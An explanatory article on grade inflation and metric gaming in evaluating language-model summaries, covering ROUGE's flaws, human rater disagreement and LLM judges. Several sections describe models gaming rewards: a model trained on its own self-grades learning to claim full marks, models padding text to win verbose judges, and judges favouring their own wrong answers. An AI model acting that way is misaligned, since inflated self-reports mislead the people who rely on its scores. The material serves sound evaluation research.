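# Grade inflation and metric gaming on tasks with no single right answer, such as summarisation

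## What grade inflation and metric gaming mean when no answer is simply correct

In the evaluation of language models, grade inflation means giving work higher marks than it merits by some chosen standard. Metric gaming means raising a score in ways that do not improve the quality it is meant to measure. Both are hardest to establish on tasks with no single right answer, such as summarisation. A language model can produce ten accurate summaries of one news article, and competent readers may still disagree about which is best.

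### The task and its graders

A summary is a short, readable text that keeps the most important information from a long document. In *SummEval*, a re-examination of how researchers score summaries, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate four qualities separately: coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the source supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence reads well) and relevance (whether the summary picks out what matters). A summary can do well on one of these and badly on another.

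Researchers often score a new summary by comparing it with a reference summary, usually written by a person. Many references come from the CNN/DailyMail collection of about 300,000 news articles, where the few bullet-point highlights attached to each article serve as its reference. These highlights are more a convenience than a model answer. Three experts recruited by Fabbri and colleagues gave the references an average of 3.26 out of 5 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, lower than the 4.16 and 4.14 they gave the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged. Many of the references contained links or teasers for other stories.

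An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score, rank or check a model's output. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes two forms: choosing the better of two answers, and marking a single answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that developers use such judges even in mathematics, for instance to decide whether 1.5 and 3/2 are the same answer. A self-grade is the mark a model gives its own output.

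Developers can also use marks to train a model through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output and receives a number, called the reward. A training program then adjusts the model to make outputs like those that earned high rewards more likely. The reward is the only information the procedure uses about what makes a summary good. Whatever score developers choose as the reward, whether a word count, a judge's mark or a self-grade, is therefore a proxy score, meaning one that stands in for quality.

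### ROUGE, and how a false summary wins

ROUGE is a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Precision (P) is the share of the summary's words that occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that occur in the summary. According to *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023), the usual form today is F1, which combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

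Suppose the reference summary is "The council approved the new bridge on Monday" and a model writes "The council rejected the new bridge on Monday". Seven of the eight words match, so precision and recall are both 7/8 and the F1 score is 0.875. Another model writes "Councillors backed plans for a new crossing", which is true, but only "new" matches. Precision is 1/7 and recall is 1/8, so the score is 2/15, or about 0.13, less than a sixth of the false summary's score.

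ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, does even worse, because the false summary shares five of seven pairs with the reference and the true one shares none. ROUGE-1 also ignores word order, so "The bridge approved the new council on Monday" scores a perfect 1. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) identifies all three weaknesses: high scores for opposite meanings, low scores for paraphrases, and high scores for scrambled text.

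*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) gives a similar case, in which a summary saying that Apollo 11 went to Mars would outscore a correct paraphrase. It recommends averaging over several varied references, which helps but is not always enough. With "Councillors backed the new crossing on Monday" as a second reference, the true summary's average rises to 0.35, while the false one's falls only to 0.70.

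ROUGE gives some information about summary quality. Fabbri and colleagues compared whole systems, using eleven reference summaries per article, and found rank correlations between ROUGE-1 and expert ratings of 0.25 for coherence, 0.41 for relevance and just over 0.5 for consistency and fluency. But a small difference in ROUGE is weak evidence that one system is better than another. Grusky showed that turning on a setting that trims words to their stems before counting raised an unchanged summariser's ROUGE-1 score by 1.68 points out of 100. The top five systems on the same dataset differed by 0.50 points on average.

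### Grade inflation as a number

Write g for the grade, q for the score on the measure taken as the standard, and E for an average over many outputs. Then

grade inflation = E[g] − E[q].

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) applies this formula to models trained on their own grades. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) defines grade inflation the same way for LLM judges of conference papers, with human reviewers' scores as the standard.

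Three summaries and three graders, all with invented numbers, show how it works:

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Average | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (q) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Grader A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Grader B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Grader C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Grader A adds 0.4 to every mark, so subtracting 0.4 corrects them. Grader B has the same average inflation but gives its best mark to the worst summary, and subtracting a constant can't correct that. Grader C shows no average inflation because it marks one summary 0.4 too high and another 0.4 too low.

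In practice too, inflated marks don't necessarily mean a worse ranking. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, mark 232 conference submissions out of ten based on their abstracts. Its marks averaged 2.13 points above those of the human reviewers, yet its ranking matched theirs about as well as a method that compared papers in pairs did (rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41, both modest). The inflation still led to poor decisions. With a pass mark of six, the model rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had placed below six.

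The formula is meaningful only if q measures quality. If ROUGE-1 is the standard in the bridge example, a careful grader appears to inflate by 0.77 when giving the true summary 0.9, and to be too harsh by 0.68 when giving the false summary 0.2. Human scores are a better standard, but they are noisy. At the conference Huang and Zhou studied, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.33, where 1 means no noise, and averaging about four reviewers' scores raised it to 0.66.

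The grade and the standard must also share a scale, which they don't necessarily do just because both run from 0 to 1. In the data of Fabbri and colleagues, experts gave summaries copied from the first three sentences of an article an average of about 4.6 out of 5 across the four qualities, or 0.89 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The same summaries have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.40. With ROUGE-1 as the standard, a grader who reproduced the experts' marks would therefore show an "inflation" of nearly 0.5 without being generous. Huang and Zhou warn of a related problem in their own results. They stretched the ratings from paired comparisons to fill the range from 1 to 10, which pulls the average towards the middle, so that method's inflation of 0.67 is not comparable with the 2.13 of direct marking. A change in the gap between grade and standard from one condition to another, with the grader's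 scale and the standard held fixed, is usually safer evidence than the size of the gap.

### Four causes of a high mark

A gap between g and q can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

A lenient grader marks everybody's work generously. Severity is how strictly a rater marks after accounting for the quality of the work. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven current models write small research projects and mark them against a 26-item rubric. When all seven marked the same first drafts, the most generous and the strictest grader differed by an average of 28 percentage points for a given writer. Six of the seven still largely agreed on the order, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Graders can be lenient even when the task is not subjective. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of graders on university-level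 mathematical proofs, Llama 4 Maverick gave an average score of 0.901, while human experts gave 0.795.

An overconfident self-grader marks its own work too high although nothing rewards it for doing so. "Overconfident" here describes the marks, not the model's beliefs. Comparing a self-grade with other judges' marks can't isolate overconfidence, because a model may grade everyone leniently. Alexander's models scored their own final submissions about 9 points above the average of the other six graders, but the models most generous to themselves tended to be generous to everyone. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lenient grader, scored itself 23 points above the others' average, while Claude Opus 5.5, a strict one, scored itself 7 points below.

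*Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than other judges do. Eleven models answered questions about images, and every model judged every answer. The analysis then allowed for each model's ability and each judge's general leniency. Suppose a model gives its own answers 80, other judges give them 65, and the model marks everyone else's answers 10 points higher than the other judges do. General leniency accounts for 10 of the 15 extra points, and self-preference for the other 5. In the study, self-preference averaged 2.6 points and was 12.9 for the smallest model. Overconfidence is measured against the standard rather than against other judges, so a model can be overconfident without self-preference if all the judges are too generous.

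A model can learn to claim high grades when its reward in training is the grade it gives itself. Writing "1.0" after any summary earns the full reward, so training strengthens that habit, while the summaries need not improve and may get worse. To distinguish this from overconfidence, an experimenter can train a second copy that also grades itself but whose grades do not affect the reward. Any extra inflation in the first copy comes from the link between grade and reward.

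A model that has learned to please an outside grader cannot set its own score, so it changes its text instead. *The Judge Who Never Admits* lists several biases in LLM judges, including verbosity bias, the tendency to score longer responses higher regardless of quality. A model rewarded by such a judge can raise its score by padding its responses. Changes in style can also raise scores. Huang and Zhou cite work by Baumann and colleagues in which an automated, mostly stylistic rewrite of 60 papers, with no new experiments, raised the scores that AI reviewers gave them.

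Metric gaming occurs when a model learns to raise its score without doing better work, either by grading itself highly or by appealing to an outside grader. Leniency and overconfidence are marking errors, not gaming, although a lenient judge may be easier to game. The inflation formula misses gaming entirely if the outside grader's score serves as both g and q, because the difference is then zero however much padding the model has learned to add. Detecting the padding requires a reference panel of stronger or independent judges whose scores aren't used in training. The panel's scores provide a check on the proxy score, but they can also be wrong.

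### Why arithmetic settles what summarisation leaves open

If a model answers 17 × 6 with 112 and gives itself full marks, anyone can work out that the answer is 102 and show that the grade is wrong. Graders of mathematics do make mistakes, as the proof-marking results show, but an expert can point to the faulty step.

Some disputes about summaries end just as quickly. If an article reports that a bridge was approved, a summary that says it was rejected is wrong. But suppose the article reports the vote, the bridge's cost and the closure of a ferry that the bridge will replace. One summary gives the vote and the cost, and another gives the vote and the ferry closure. Two readers can agree that both summaries are accurate and agree on what each omits, yet prefer different ones because one reader pays the local taxes and the other takes the ferry to work. Rereading the article will not settle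 their disagreement. This is rating indeterminacy, which means that more than one rating of the same item is defensible. A self-grade of 0.9 for either summary may be too high, but no single check can prove it.

Discussion among experts reduces such differences but does not remove them. Fabbri and colleagues had their three experts review the summaries they had scored differently, this time seeing one another's scores. Agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect, but the experts still differed most on relevance and coherence.

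The same difficulty affects any test of an LLM judge against human raters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores correlated at 0.575 with the average of three human raters on an image-generation task with an external target to match. On two open-ended tasks, outreach and acronym building, the correlations were 0.171 and 0.156. The human raters also agreed less with one another on those two tasks, so the low correlations are weak evidence that the judge scored poorly.

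## How readers and judges disagree about the same summary

*SummEval* made it possible to measure how experts and crowd workers disagree about summaries, because both groups rated the same ones. Fabbri and colleagues chose 100 articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail collection and collected 16 systems' summaries of each, for 1,600 summaries in all. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

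The raters saw each article with five summaries at a time, in random order. One of the five was always the reference summary, which served as a common point of comparison. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks. The three experts had all written about summarisation, two for academic conferences and one in a student thesis. The crowd workers and experts followed the same instructions.

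### Agreement within a group and between groups

Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average squared difference between the marks that different raters gave the same summary. D_e is the average squared difference between any two marks in the data, whichever summaries they belong to. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when their marks agree no more than randomly shuffled marks would.

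Alpha depends on the summaries as well as on the raters. Suppose two raters mark two batches of four summaries:

| | Marks from the two raters | D_o | D_e | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed batch | 1 and 2, 2 and 2, 4 and 4, 5 and 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.875 |
| Good batch | 4 and 5, 4 and 4, 5 and 5, 5 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

In each batch, the raters agree exactly on two summaries and differ by one point on the other two. One point is small compared with the gap between the good and bad summaries in the mixed batch, but it is the whole range of marks in the good batch. Alpha can therefore fall as systems improve, even if the raters are just as careful as before. It also falls when one rater is stricter than another, though a statistical model can estimate that difference separately.

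*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a different index, which compares the variance among raters with the largest variance the scale allows. That index would be above 0.9 for both batches in the table, so the study's figure of 0.68 for the clarity of summaries can't be compared with an alpha of 0.68. It still shows that the study's raters agreed less about clarity than about the other qualities of a summary.

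*SummEval* measured agreement among its annotators with alpha, which was initially 0.41 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowd workers. Fabbri and colleagues considered both figures too low. The experts then reviewed only their largest disagreements, and their alpha rose to 0.71. If one expert's mark was more than two points from another's, and the other two experts were within a point of each other, the outlier reconsidered. All three reconsidered any other gap of more than two points.

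Some of the rise in the experts' alpha, from 0.41 to 0.71, probably came from correcting mistakes. But the experts could see one another's marks, and Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled the revised marks towards the first-round average. The earlier figure is therefore the better guide to how much experts agree when working independently, although it also reflects their mistakes.

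Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's marks for every summary and found almost no correlation between experts and crowd workers. Yet the crowd workers had agreed among themselves slightly more than the experts did in their first round. Random marking would have produced an alpha near zero, so the crowd workers were probably responding to something in common, but not to what the experts were marking. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that a crowd worker's general impression of a summary influenced all four marks, because the marks varied in much the same way on every dimension.

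Their examples include three summaries of a news story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover:

| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Contains factual errors | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
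| Accurate but repeats words | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The second summary contains the false statement that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts took three points off its consistency score for this error, while the crowd workers took off very little. The third summary is factually correct but contains the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts lowered its fluency score and left its consistency score at 5.0. The crowd workers gave it a lower consistency score than the summary with the factual errors, which Fabbri and colleagues count as a mistake because the workers had treated a fluency problem as a factual one. The crowd workers also gave this summary their lowest fluency score, so they had penalised the repetition under several headings at once.

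Such disagreement matters more when the marks are used to rank individual summaries than when they are used to rank whole systems. Fabbri and colleagues cite 2012 research by Owczarzak and colleagues, which found that inconsistent marking left the ranking of systems largely unchanged but made the ranking of individual summaries unstable. Marking errors can cancel out when a system's marks are averaged over a hundred articles.

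### References that lose to the article's opening

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI had labellers mark news summaries on a seven-point scale. The first three sentences of an article averaged 6.23, against 5.54 for the CNN/DailyMail references. These labellers were a different group from the three *SummEval* experts, which suggests that the experts' low marks for the references were not peculiar to them.

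Length explains part of this lead. The opening sentences averaged 475 characters and the references 314, and longer summaries tend to cover more. Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to estimate that the opening sentences would score 5.68 if they were as short as the references, which cuts the lead from 0.69 to 0.14. The lead shrinks less if the references are lengthened instead. They gained only 0.14 points for each extra 100 characters, so at 475 characters they would score about 5.77, which is still 0.46 behind.

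To find out whether the labellers were making mistakes, Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of the comparisons themselves. In 20 of them, the labeller had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference, while the reference had won by that much in only seven. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point of the article, often because the site's editors had written the highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset omits. Ten contained information that was not in the article. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labellers had judged reasonably and that treating these highlights as reference summaries may be a mistake.

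*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) showed how weak references affect ROUGE scores. It compared three systems on 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. GPT-3, an OpenAI model, received only an instruction to summarise the article in a set number of sentences. BRIO was trained on the reference summaries of the relevant dataset, and T0 on a mixture of tasks that included those datasets. Three readers per article picked the best and worst summaries, with ties allowed.

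| | GPT-3 | BRIO | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: best by majority vote (% of articles) | 58 | 36 | 8 |
| CNN: ROUGE-1 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 35.1 |
| BBC: best by majority vote (% of articles) | 57 | 20 | 30 |
| BBC: ROUGE-1 | 28.8 | 49.7 | 44.2 |

GPT-3, the readers' favourite, had the lowest ROUGE scores for both news sources. The scores come from older articles with existing references, so they compare the systems, not the particular summaries that readers saw. The gaps are still too wide to dismiss as noise. ROUGE measures resemblance to the references, and BRIO had trained on references of that kind. Readers liked the style of GPT-3's summaries of the CNN articles, which gave a fuller overview with fewer names and figures, but the references weren't written that way.

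The majority votes don't show how much readers disagreed. All three readers agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60% at least one reader chose the runner-up as best. Goyal and colleagues deliberately did not define quality. They asked readers to pick the summaries they would want to see while browsing the web, and the readers' written reasons showed that they wanted different things.

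### Human summaries ahead in 2026

Studies of this kind encouraged the view that language models had solved summarisation. In one of them, Pu and colleagues (2023) concluded that conventional summarisation research was no longer necessary. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested that view on five models they accessed between March and May 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5. Their five datasets covered Chinese web novels, research papers retold as science news, groups of news articles about one event, recorded scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages.

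For each of 1,820 source documents, three crowd raters read the source and six anonymous summaries, one by a human and five by models. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence.

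Liu and colleagues also used the five models to judge summaries of 11,499 documents, discarding each model's marks for its own summaries to reduce self-preference. Human summaries won 70% to 95% of these comparisons. The judges again rated them higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but the gaps on coherence and conciseness were smaller and less consistent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar training may share biases. But a shared bias towards model-written prose would have counted against the human summaries, so it is unlikely to explain their lead.

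The selection of the crowd raters is a more serious concern. Candidates first marked 20 samples that an expert had already marked, and only the 167 out of 787 whose marks correlated at 0.65 or more with the expert's on every dimension passed. Liu and colleagues later excluded anyone whose marks drifted too far from the other raters'. Agreement between raters (alpha) in the final data was between 0.70 and 0.84, far above the 0.49 of the *SummEval* crowd. This procedure removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones whose idea of a good summary differs from the expert's, and each dataset had only one expert. The results describe readers who broadly share that expert's standards, and a wider public might rate the summaries differently.

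### Why the findings can coexist

These studies use different kinds of human summary. CNN/DailyMail highlights appear beside a headline on a news site and were never meant to stand alone. The 2026 datasets use summaries such as editors' synopses of novels and the official summaries of EU laws. Human summaries can therefore be rated below model summaries in one setting and above them in the other, even if the ability of people and models hasn't changed.

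Liu and colleagues also commissioned new human summaries, mainly to check whether the models had seen the published ones in training. They recruited 81 crowd workers, gave them the same instructions as the models and up to two hours per document, and forbade AI tools. In all five datasets, the 120 new summaries did better against the models than the published ones had, on both informativeness and faithfulness. On the science papers, for example, the human lead in informativeness grew from 0.34 to 0.43 points. But the writers had passed the same screening as the raters, so their summaries may have suited those raters unusually well.

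The length of the source matters too. Liu and colleagues divided the science papers into three equal groups by length. In the shortest group, human summaries led by 0.18 points on informativeness and trailed slightly on coherence. In the longest, they led by 0.54 points on informativeness and 0.13 on coherence. The CNN articles in the dataset Goyal and colleagues describe average about 760 words, so a summariser has less to select from and lose track of. Summary length, which helped the opening sentences in 2020, can't explain the human lead in 2026, because the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources than the models' were.

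Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for the earlier results. A single overall choice mixes writing quality with content quality, so a polished summary may win even if it leaves things out. That may well have happened when Goyal and colleagues asked for a preference without defining quality. But the raters in 2026 also ranked the summaries overall, and the human summaries won that ranking too, so asking for an overall judgement is not enough to make models win. These raters may have given content more weight because they had just marked informativeness and faithfulness separately. Having some raters rank the summaries without marking them first would test this.

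The choice of prompt makes a smaller difference. On a subset of 120 documents, human summaries beat the average model on informativeness 71% of the time with the standard prompt, 75% with a one-sentence prompt, and 66% when the models first had to list the source's main claims and the evidence for them.

Fact-checking rules can change the result. Suppose an article reports that a council has approved a bridge, and a summary adds that the council rejected a similar plan in 2019. If this is true but absent from the article, a checker who can search the web will accept it, while one who has only the article must mark it as unsupported. The labelling instructions of Stiennon and colleagues applied the stricter rule, allowing a summary at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy if it contained anything the source did not mention.

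Liu and colleagues ran automatic fact checks that split each summary into separate claims and calculated what share of them the evidence supported. They ran the checks both with the source alone as evidence and with web pages added. On science papers, human summaries scored 0.689 with the source alone, while the models averaged 0.741. With web pages added, the human summaries scored higher than the models', which Liu and colleagues attribute to science writers adding correct background for lay readers. On the other four datasets, human summaries led by about 0.06 even with the source alone, so the choice of evidence changed which summaries scored higher on only one of the five datasets.

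Whether background information counts as a fault depends on the assignment. The models' instructions for the science papers invited them to explain technical terms, but the instructions for the other four datasets forbade outside information. Two fact-checkers applying different rules could reach opposite verdicts on the same summary and both be correct by their own rule.

### Carelessness, interpretation and values

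A careless rater would probably mark the same summary differently the next day. Liu and colleagues tested for this by repeating 5% of their samples. Combining several people's judgements reduces the effect of random errors, because they partly cancel. In the OpenAI study, labellers and researchers chose between two summaries, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. A single labeller agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers agreed 77% of the time.

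Discussion can catch mistakes. The OpenAI researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that increase may come from people persuading one another or deferring to a colleague, so it doesn't show that nearly all the original disagreement was error.

*LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summaries of long documents that combine text and tables, had three people rate each summary independently. On the dimension where they agreed most, all three gave the same rating in 74.8% of cases and were within one point of each other in 80.6%. Their ratings therefore differed by exactly one point in only 5.8% of cases and by two or more points in 19.4%. Small lapses of attention would more naturally produce many one-point differences. The wider gaps suggest that some raters saw a problem that others missed,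 or understood the question differently.

A rater who misunderstands a criterion can misapply it the same way every time, so repeated ratings won't expose the misunderstanding. Clearer instructions might help, but adding more raters won't if they all share the misunderstanding, as the *SummEval* crowd workers may have done when they lowered the consistency score for repeated words.

Sometimes the source itself makes a criterion hard to apply. In *MAPLE* (2026), a project on summarising medical articles, pairs of annotators picked out the sentences relevant to particular aspects of each article. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was at least 0.93 for funding, trial registration and blinding (whether participants and doctors knew who was receiving which treatment), but only 0.44 for the comparator (the treatment the new one is tested against). Carelessness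 would have lowered agreement on funding too. *MAPLE* attributes the low figure to trials of combined therapies, where it is not always clear which treatment is being tested and which is the comparison.

People can also understand the criteria the same way, agree on every mark, and still prefer different summaries. Stiennon and colleagues describe a post by a bride-to-be who dreads shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and has trouble organising her bridal party. Summary A covers both worries but includes a doubt about whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite expresses. Summary B is entirely accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. Their instructions ranked capturing the essence of a post above accuracy but set no strict rules for trading one against the other. Stiennon and colleagues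 chose this case from ten disputed ones to illustrate the conflict, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

Readers can agree on every mark and still prefer different summaries, because they weight accuracy and coverage differently. Suppose every reader scores summary A at 4 out of 7 for accuracy and 5 for coverage, and summary B at 7 and 3. A reader who puts a weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on coverage scores A at 5 − w and B at 3 + 4w overall. Readers with w below 0.4 therefore prefer A, and those with w above 0.4 prefer B.

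*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement in its data to this kind of difference. Readers compared stories by leading models for psychological depth, some valuing a clear narrative more and others emotional immediacy, and alpha averaged only 0.07. The stories were also close in quality. That lowers alpha by itself, as in the good batch above, and makes individual priorities more likely to decide the choice.

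Readers' priorities for a summary depend partly on what they need to know. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) compared automatic scores with individual readers' choices between summaries. The score that agreed best with readers was SummaQA, which tests how well a question-answering program can use the summary to fill in names removed from the source. Its alpha with the readers was only 0.173, and ROUGE-1's was 0.077. Two scores built to account for the reader's needs had an alpha of −0.150 when the LLM judge Prometheus applied them, meaning they disagreed with the readers more often than chance would predict.

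## Why an unclear standard lets models overrate their own work

A grader can raise a summary's score without saying anything false about it. Suppose a summary earns 5 out of 5 for fluency and 2 for coverage, and every reader accepts both marks. With equal weights, its overall score is 3.5. If the grader instead gives fluency a weight of 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. Readers can check the coverage mark against the source article, but they can't check the weights that way. The extra 1.2 points are inflation if the standard uses equal weights, but not if it also gives fluency a weight of 0.9.

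### How a self-grade rises without a false statement

A fixed weight doesn't always inflate a grader's average, because a weight that helps fluent summaries hurts thorough but clumsy ones. The average rises if the weight follows each summary's strengths. Here the same summary appears beside one with the opposite marks:

| | Fluency | Coverage | Equal weights | 0.9 on fluency | 0.9 on the higher mark |
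|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but thin | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Thorough but clumsy | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Write H for the higher of the two marks and L for the lower. Moving from equal weights to 0.9 on the higher mark adds

(0.9H + 0.1L) − (0.5H + 0.5L) = 0.4(H − L),

which is never negative. If the two marks differ by one point on average, the shifting weight inflates the average score by 0.4.

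A model that grades every summary generously is lenient, while one that does so only for its own summaries shows self-preference. A single score of 4.7 isn't enough to tell which is happening. An experimenter could find out by taking summaries that independent raters had marked 5 and 2, some written by the model and some by other writers, and comparing the overall scores the model gives them.

Shared taste between writer and grader can raise a self-grade even if the model's weights are never updated. Training that leads a model to write flowing prose may also lead it to grade flowing prose highly. Such a model could give its own summaries 4.7 and clumsy ones 2.3 while applying the same standard to all of them, and it would also give 4.7 to another model's summary in the same style. The high self-grade then shows that the writing suits the grader's taste, which is unsurprising when the same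 model wrote it.

Doubtful cases can also raise the grade a model gives its own work. Suppose a summary makes ten statements. The article clearly supports eight, and the other two are arguable, such as "the council agreed to pay for the bridge" where the article reports only that the council "backed" it. The share of supported statements is 0.8 if the grader rejects both arguable statements and 1.0 if it accepts both. A model that took "backed" as a promise of money when it wrote the summary may well read the word the same way when it grades the summary, and so count the statement as supported.

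Psychologists have found a similar effect in people. In *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation*, Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989) found that students rated themselves further above their peers on ambiguous traits, such as being sophisticated, than on specific ones, such as being punctual. When the researchers specified the criteria for a trait, students given a shorter list rated themselves lower. The study is a precedent, not evidence about language models, and the cause may differ. People may want to think well of themselves, whereas a model could give itself high marks because its writing and its marking come from the same training.

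### Recognising and preferring one's own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported the first careful test of self-preference on summaries. The test used 1,000 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 summarised every article in the same format as the human summary.

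Each model then saw an article with two summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. The prompts did not name the writers. One asked which summary was better, and another asked which one the model had written. Because models often favour an option for its position, Panickssery and colleagues asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the probability that the model assigned to its own. A score of 0.5 means the model showed no preference on the first question, or no ability to tell the summaries apart on the second.

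GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all recognised their own summaries more often than chance. GPT-4 did so 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could effectively distinguish its summaries only from human ones. Recognition here means giving the right answer and doesn't imply that a model has any notion of itself. The models also preferred their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. But reversing the order of the summaries changed GPT-4's answer in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so Llama 2's choices contain little information about anything except position.

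The study had no human ratings of the competing summaries, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a model may prefer its own summary because it is better. This is a serious possibility for CNN/DailyMail, because readers had rated its human highlights below the opening sentences of the articles. Comparisons between models are more informative. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 over GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 over GPT-4's. If the two models agreed on every pair, these scores would add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. The real scores also added up to more than 1, so on some articles both models leaned towards their own summary. In arithmetic, at least one of them would be wrong, but with summaries each might be weighing the criteria in a defensible way that happens to suit its own style.

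To test whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out those summaries. They used examples from 500 articles for training and tested the models on the other 500 articles in each collection. Both models came to recognise their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Training on one collection also had this effect on the other.

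Further checks addressed other explanations:

- Fine-tuning might have improved the models' writing and so earned the stronger preference. It apparently hadn't, because judges gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average preference of only 0.46 over the originals, after the exclusion of some runs that had ruined the writing altogether.
- Fine-tuning of any kind might have increased self-preference. Models trained to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels fell on the same line as the others, so their preference still moved with their recognition.
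- A label might be enough to change the choice. When the prompt named the writers but swapped the names, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the XSum summary that carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or to Llama 2.

These results support a causal link but don't prove one, as Panickssery and colleagues accept. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices. If a model already leans slightly towards its own text on both questions, greater confidence could push both scores away from 0.5. The results for individual pairs are mixed. The rank correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 when GPT-3.5 was trained on XSum, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

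### Deserved preference on tasks with an answer key

Because summaries lack a clear measure of quality, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, instead used tasks where a program can check each answer: competition-style mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming problems (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders and ties allowed. The seven opponents were the same for every judge so that the judges could be compared.

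The analysis of bias kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Suppose there are 100 such pairs, with the judge's own answer correct in 90 and wrong in 10. The judge picks its own answer in 88 of the 90 and in 8 of the 10. Two measures then give very different impressions:

- The deserved share is the proportion of its self-preferring choices that are correct, 88/96 or about 92%.
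- The harmful rate is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is wrong, 8/10 or 80%.

The strongest models showed this pattern. The deserved share for both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B was above 95% on MATH500 and between 81% and 89% on the other two tasks. Yet when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. On MMLU, the harmful rate rose from 30% for the smallest Llama judge to 73% for Llama-3.3-70B. The harmful rate was less closely related to ability for programming.

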